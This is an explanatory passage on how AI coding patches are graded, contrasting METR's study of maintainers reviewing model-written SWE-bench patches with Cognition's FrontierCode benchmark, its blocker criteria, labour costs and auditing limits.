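A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, may reject even a patch that behaves correctly. They have to read and modify the code for years, so they also care whether a change is clear and follows the project's conventions.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original developers' fixes and accepted only 68 per cent, though the projects had merged all 47.

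METR used this result to adjust for disagreement and changing standards:

adjusted merge rate = observed merge rate / 0.68

For example, a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34 per cent of tasks has an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

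Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught those. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. In METR's earlier study of 18 tasks, agents also often wrote code that worked but needed changes before anyone could use it.

The results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

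METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that 59.4 per cent of the tasks in its audit were flawed, because OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 often failed. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have other faults that a maintainer would reject.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

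FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, defines success by the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging them.

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests, which a model can first adapt to the agent's function names and wording |
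| The project still works and meets its formatting rules | Runs commands that build and check the code |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model judge |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | Has a model judge compare the changes with written criteria |

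Adapting the tests could prevent a false failure like the one in pylint, since the model could replace the expected function name with the one the agent chose. But a careless adaptation might remove a real requirement.

The maintainer marks each criterion as either a blocker, if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it, or a lesser sign of quality. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Otherwise it scores zero.

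Before a task is released, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then with a valid solution that differs from the reference. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the criteria rank them sensibly. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

In FrontierCode's first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which also assesses whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported that the model scored 49.1 per cent on version 2.0, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. Because the two versions differ, their scores can't be compared to measure progress between the models.

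### What the stricter standard gains and costs

A mergeability standard can detect faults that don't affect a program's output. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker. If someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

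This check resembles the pylint test because both reject a working patch for how its author wrote it. The FrontierCode requirement has a practical reason, though, while only the tests required the name get_annotation. Even so, another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a small change later. Opinions on fixes do differ, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of those that projects had merged.

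Written criteria make grading more consistent, since every agent faces the same blockers, but other maintainers might have chosen different ones. Cognition could test this by having a second maintainer of each project review a sample of patches without seeing the criteria. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

The standard also requires a lot of labor. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. By comparison, the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for V2 spent 404 hours in total, and UTBoost's model fees averaged $1.60 per task.

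Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as they audited SWE-bench. The claim that FrontierCode makes 81 per cent fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks comes from Cognition's own analysis. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

A single FrontierCode score also can't show why a patch failed. A patch that doesn't fix the bug and a working patch that breaks a convention both score zero if they fail a blocker. METR reported failed tests, broken functionality and poor code quality separately, so readers can see how many of the rejected patches worked.
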